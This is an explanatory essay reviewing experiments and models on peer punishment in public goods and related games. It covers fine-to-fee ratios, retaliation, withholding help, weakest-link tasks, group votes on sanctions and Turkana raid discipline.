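Free riding gains a player 12 tokens when everyone else's contributions are fixed, since each token held back is worth 0.6. To remove that gain, the others must spend 4 tokens if the fine is three times the fee, or 12 if the fine equals the fee. A large fine with a low fee is therefore a better threat, but it is also more tempting to anyone who wants to hurt a rival, and the group loses more each time someone uses it.

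In *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, Egas and Riedl varied how much a player paid to punish and how much the punished player lost. In different versions, a player paid 1 to remove 3, 1 to remove 1, 3 to remove 3, or 3 to remove 1. The participants were Dutch speakers from well beyond the usual student population. Punishment sustained cooperation only when paying 1 removed 3, yet players earned least in that version, presumably because they punished so much more.

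The share of punishment that fell on more cooperative players also depended on the price. Sylwester and colleagues report that it was 28 per cent in the cheap version and about a fifth in the two versions where the fee equalled the fine. Even when punishers lost three times as much as their targets, 13 per cent of their acts were antisocial. Making fines expensive reduces antisocial punishment but doesn't eliminate it, and it also removes the useful fines.

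The only exception Dreber and colleagues found was *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005), which varied how much each token spent on punishing took from the target. Contributions rose with every increase in the fine. With the most severe fines, contributions were nearly complete and the group was better off than without punishment. With weak fines, contributions still declined and the group was worse off. The two experiments therefore had similar results for contributions but different results for earnings, probably because punishment raises earnings only once players contribute so much that hardly anyone has to punish.

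*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) followed groups of ten through successive generations of players, so that habits had longer to develop. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent. When it cost 2 cents, they fell, then recovered after three or four generations. When it cost 5 cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations.

How severe a fine should be also depends on how much a group would cooperate without it. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* used the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each wants the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Severe fines helped only when shovelling was so unrewarding that few people would otherwise have done it.

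A simulation by Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its players live on a grid, and in certain groups some of them double both the fee they pay to punish and the fine they impose on defectors. Doubling in groups where at least half the members contributed eliminated defectors at a fine 10 to 20 per cent lower than doubling in groups with fewer contributors. The two results differ because the snowdrift experiment varied how rewarding cooperation was for everyone, whereas the simulation varied where punishers spent their money. Heavy fines help cooperators expand at the edge of a region of defectors, but convert nobody deep inside it.

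This assumes that people receive the fine the punisher intended. In online public goods games reported in *The cost of noise* (2022), the effect of a fine was partly random. Players spent more on punishing, and more of the punishment fell on cooperators. Contributions did not rise, so players lost from both the fines and the smaller pot.

### When the target can hit back

In most experiments, players cannot tell who punished them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players see who had fined them and by how much, and pay to fine that person in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have without punishment. In an earlier working paper, Nikiforakis reports that contributions declined both when groups stayed together and when players changed partners.

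Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran an experiment in Melbourne to test whether a longer game would repair this damage, with ten groups in each of three conditions. In the standard punishment condition, players could fine one another once per round, and they received new identification numbers every round, so nobody could take revenge in a later round. In the open condition, the numbers stayed the same and a round continued as long as somebody kept punishing. Players could retaliate, wait to see what others did, or punish those who had failed to punish.

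| Condition | Rounds | Contribution | Lost to fees and fines | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1–15 | 5.9 | 0 | 23.5 |
| | 16–30 | 4.5 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Standard punishment | 1–15 | 12.3 | 3.8 | 23.6 |
| | 16–30 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 27.7 |
| Open punishment | 1–15 | 12.7 | 4.2 | 23.5 |
| | 16–30 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 24.3 |

Contributions were about as high in the open condition as in the standard one, so retaliation did not destroy cooperation as it had in the earlier experiment. But some players carried on feuds, and their groups kept losing about 3 tokens per player per round after groups in the standard condition had almost stopped punishing. Earnings in the later rounds were not significantly different from those of players who could not punish at all.

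The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because with ten groups in each condition, the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment was not significant either. Still, the safest reading is that a long game helps a group only if punishment dies down, and that targets who can identify their punishers may keep it going.

Letting people talk may change this. Andrighetto et al. added communication to a public goods game with punishment and counter-punishment. Contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. If people can explain a fine or agree on what everyone should contribute, those who are fined may have less reason to retaliate.

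### Withholding help instead

A person who meets a cheat again can stop cooperating with them instead of punishing them. Dreber and colleagues compared the two responses by having 104 participants in Boston play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, players could cooperate, defect or punish, except in the control games, where they could only cooperate or defect. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another. Cooperating meant paying 1 to give the partner 2 in one version and 3 in another. Defecting meant taking 1 from the partner, and punishing meant paying 1 to make the partner lose 4.

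The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21 to 52 per cent when cooperating gave the partner 2 units, and from 43 to 60 per cent when it gave 3. Average payoffs didn't change significantly, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation. Each cooperative choice added 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, a defection added nothing, and a punishment removed 5.

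| Benefit of cooperating | Can players punish? | Cooperative choices | Punishing choices | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

Fewer than one choice in twelve was a punishment, and that was enough to cancel the gain from a large rise in cooperation.

The players who earned the most punished the least. In the version with the smaller benefit, none of the top five ever punished. When a partner defected, successful players tended to defect in return, while unsuccessful ones tended to punish. Dreber and colleagues conclude that punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation and may have evolved to establish dominance.

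*When Punishment Pays* objects that this result follows from the design. Players had to give up a chance to cooperate or defect to punish, whereas in a public goods game they decide about punishment afterwards. Pairs also hardly need punishment, because a player who stops cooperating hurts only the cheat, whereas in a larger group this hurts everyone else too. The payoffs strengthen the objection, because defecting in this game takes 1 from the partner and gives it to the defector. Defection therefore already works as a fine that the punisher keeps, so it is no surprise that it did better than a fine that costs the punisher 1.

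The objection limits the conclusion to pairs, but much of ordinary life consists of dealings between two people. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), players of unequal strength played a repeated two-player game in which they could punish each other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no additional benefit, and sometimes made them more likely to defect again and to retaliate.

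Raihani and Bshary argue that the same problem affects the evidence from larger groups. Experimenters often report that punished players contribute more in the next round, but low contributors tend to move towards the group's average anyway, and many analyses do not separate this from the effect of the fine. Some experiments that did found that the fine added nothing. The higher contributions in groups that can punish may instead come from the threat of punishment and from cooperators who feel safe enough to keep contributing.

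Withholding help can also work among people who seldom meet the same partner twice, if they know one another's reputations. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak modelled this in 2009 with donors who can help a recipient, refuse to help, or give up some of their own payoff to punish. They examined every social norm that judges donors by what they did and by the recipient's reputation, and they allowed for mistakes in people's opinions of one another. Punishment made the population better off only in a narrow range of conditions, and people usually did better by refusing to help those with a bad reputation.

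Refusing to help a cheat has an advantage over fining them, because it uses up nothing and lets the donor keep what they would have given. But it works only if people know each other's reputations and the cheat needs help that others can withhold. For example, a village can't easily exclude a polluting household from the benefits of a clean river.

### Jobs that fail if one person shirks

The public goods game adds contributions together, so a free rider benefits from whatever the others give. Other joint work depends on the smallest contribution. A flood wall protects a town only as well as its lowest section, so one person who skimps wastes the effort of the rest. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) compared the two kinds of task in Valencia, in a region where earlier experiments had found a lot of antisocial punishment.

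Groups of four played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it, and each player received 50 units per round. If cᵢ is what player i contributes, the payoffs are:

- ordinary task: 50 − cᵢ + 0.5 × (sum of all contributions)
- weakest-link task: 50 − cᵢ + 2 × (lowest contribution)

In both tasks, everyone earns 100 if all contribute 50, and 50 if nobody contributes. The payoffs differ when one player gives nothing and the other three give 50. In the ordinary task, the free rider earns 125 and the others earn 75. In the weakest-link task, the player who gave nothing earns 50 and the others earn nothing, so that player earns half of the 100 they would have earned by giving 50 too.

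| Task | Output without punishment | Output with punishment | Earnings gain without punishment | Earnings gain with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41% | 60% | 41% | 18% |
| Weakest-link | 53% | 83% | 46% | 69% |

The table gives output as a share of the maximum, and earnings as a share of the possible gain from 50 to 100 units. In the ordinary task, punishment raised output by nearly half but cut the gain in earnings by more than half. Eleven of the 15 groups in that task earned less with punishment than without it, whereas 11 of the 14 groups in the weakest-link task earned more.

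Players punished low contributors about as often in both tasks, but they punished people who had given more than themselves in 33 per cent of cases in the ordinary task and only 8 per cent in the weakest-link task. In the ordinary task, high contributors lowered their contributions towards everyone else's, whereas in the weakest-link task they kept them high and waited for the others to catch up.

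One reason may be that nobody gains by giving little in the weakest-link task. A low contributor there is probably afraid that others will give little too, and a fine makes it easier to believe that everyone will give more next time. The target can then earn more by giving more, whereas a free rider in the ordinary task has to give up an advantage to do so.

The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect, because every group played with punishment after 20 rounds of practice and no group continued without it for comparison. Some of the improvement in the weakest-link task may come from experience and a fresh start. But that wouldn't explain why earnings didn't improve in the ordinary task after the same fresh start, so the difference between the tasks is better supported than the gain within either one.

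At the other extreme, some tasks aren't worth the group doing at all. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which contributions lowered the earnings of both the contributor and the group. Players who could punish contributed more, and so earned less. Many people thought contributing was the right thing to do even though it was wasteful. Measuring only contributions would wrongly count punishment as a success here.

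### Letting the group decide who may be punished

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose before each of 30 rounds between a community where members could punish and reward one another and one where they could not. Only about a third chose the community with sanctions at first, but by the end nearly everyone had joined it and was contributing almost everything.

Letting players choose their community is a more demanding test than assigning them to a condition, because players who found punishment harmful could leave. But choice also favored the community with sanctions, since the first people to join it were willing to live with punishment and later arrivals joined a group that already had a habit of contributing. The group's success is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if an authority suddenly gave the same powers to a group with no such habit.

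Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) had groups vote on whom members could punish. Players could allow fines on people who contributed less than average, on people who contributed more, on both or on neither. At first, most groups voted against punishment. With experience, most came to allow fines on low contributors only, and no group ever voted to allow fines on high contributors. Groups that allowed fines only on low contributors had high contributions and high earnings.

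A majority can therefore protect cooperators from the minority who would fine them. In the models discussed earlier, a similar effect required loners who couldn't be punished, reliable reputations or visible institutions. But Ertan, Page and Putterman ran their experiment in the United States, where antisocial punishment is rare. A vote might go the same way in Muscat or Athens, since even people who sometimes fine cooperators may not want a rule that exposes everyone to such fines, but a result from one country can't show whether it would.

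Herrmann and colleagues' comparison of 16 cities also suggests that informal punishment works better where the police and courts are effective, because fewer people there punish cooperators. If so, informal punishment is least likely to leave people better off in societies with weak police and courts, where they most need to enforce cooperation themselves.

### Outside the laboratory

People in experiments have few ways to respond to a cheat other than paying to fine them, and Raihani and Bshary think this may be why they punish so much. In everyday life people can refuse to help a cheat, leave, or drive the cheat out of the group. Some communities compensate the victim instead of penalising the offender. People in small-scale societies are also less willing than Western students to pay for punishment in laboratory games, and they are especially reluctant to punish on behalf of somebody else.

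Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, watched how strangers responded when someone broke a norm in public. Bystanders could confront the person, or punish indirectly by withholding help. Neither response became more common when the violation was more serious. People were more worried about retaliation after a serious violation, which made confronting the offender riskier when it was most needed. In most models, the fine at least keeps pace with the offence. If strangers punish small and large offences equally, somebody who is going to break a norm anyway has little reason to choose a smaller violation.

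The best field evidence that punishment can help a group comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central government. In 2011 Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd published a study of 88 Turkana cattle raids on neighbouring peoples. A typical raid involved several hundred warriors, most of them neither relatives nor everyday companions. Some men deserted or hung back, and their communities beat and fined them. Because the warriors risk death for benefits that other people share, the usual explanations, such as kinship and repeated dealings between pairs, do not explain their cooperation well.

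Turkana punishment differs from the typical laboratory kind. The community punishes together, so an offender has no single punisher to take revenge on, and people agree about what counts as cowardice. Groups in the laboratory tend to gain from punishment under these conditions. The study does not measure what the Turkana lose through punishing, and it could hardly compare them with otherwise identical Turkana who do not punish.

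The raids also show that whether punishment makes people better off depends on whose earnings count. Punishing deserters helps the Turkana take cattle and defend their own, but it leaves the people they raid worse off. In a laboratory game, the experimenter provides the pot, so a well-disciplined group can gain without anyone else having to lose.
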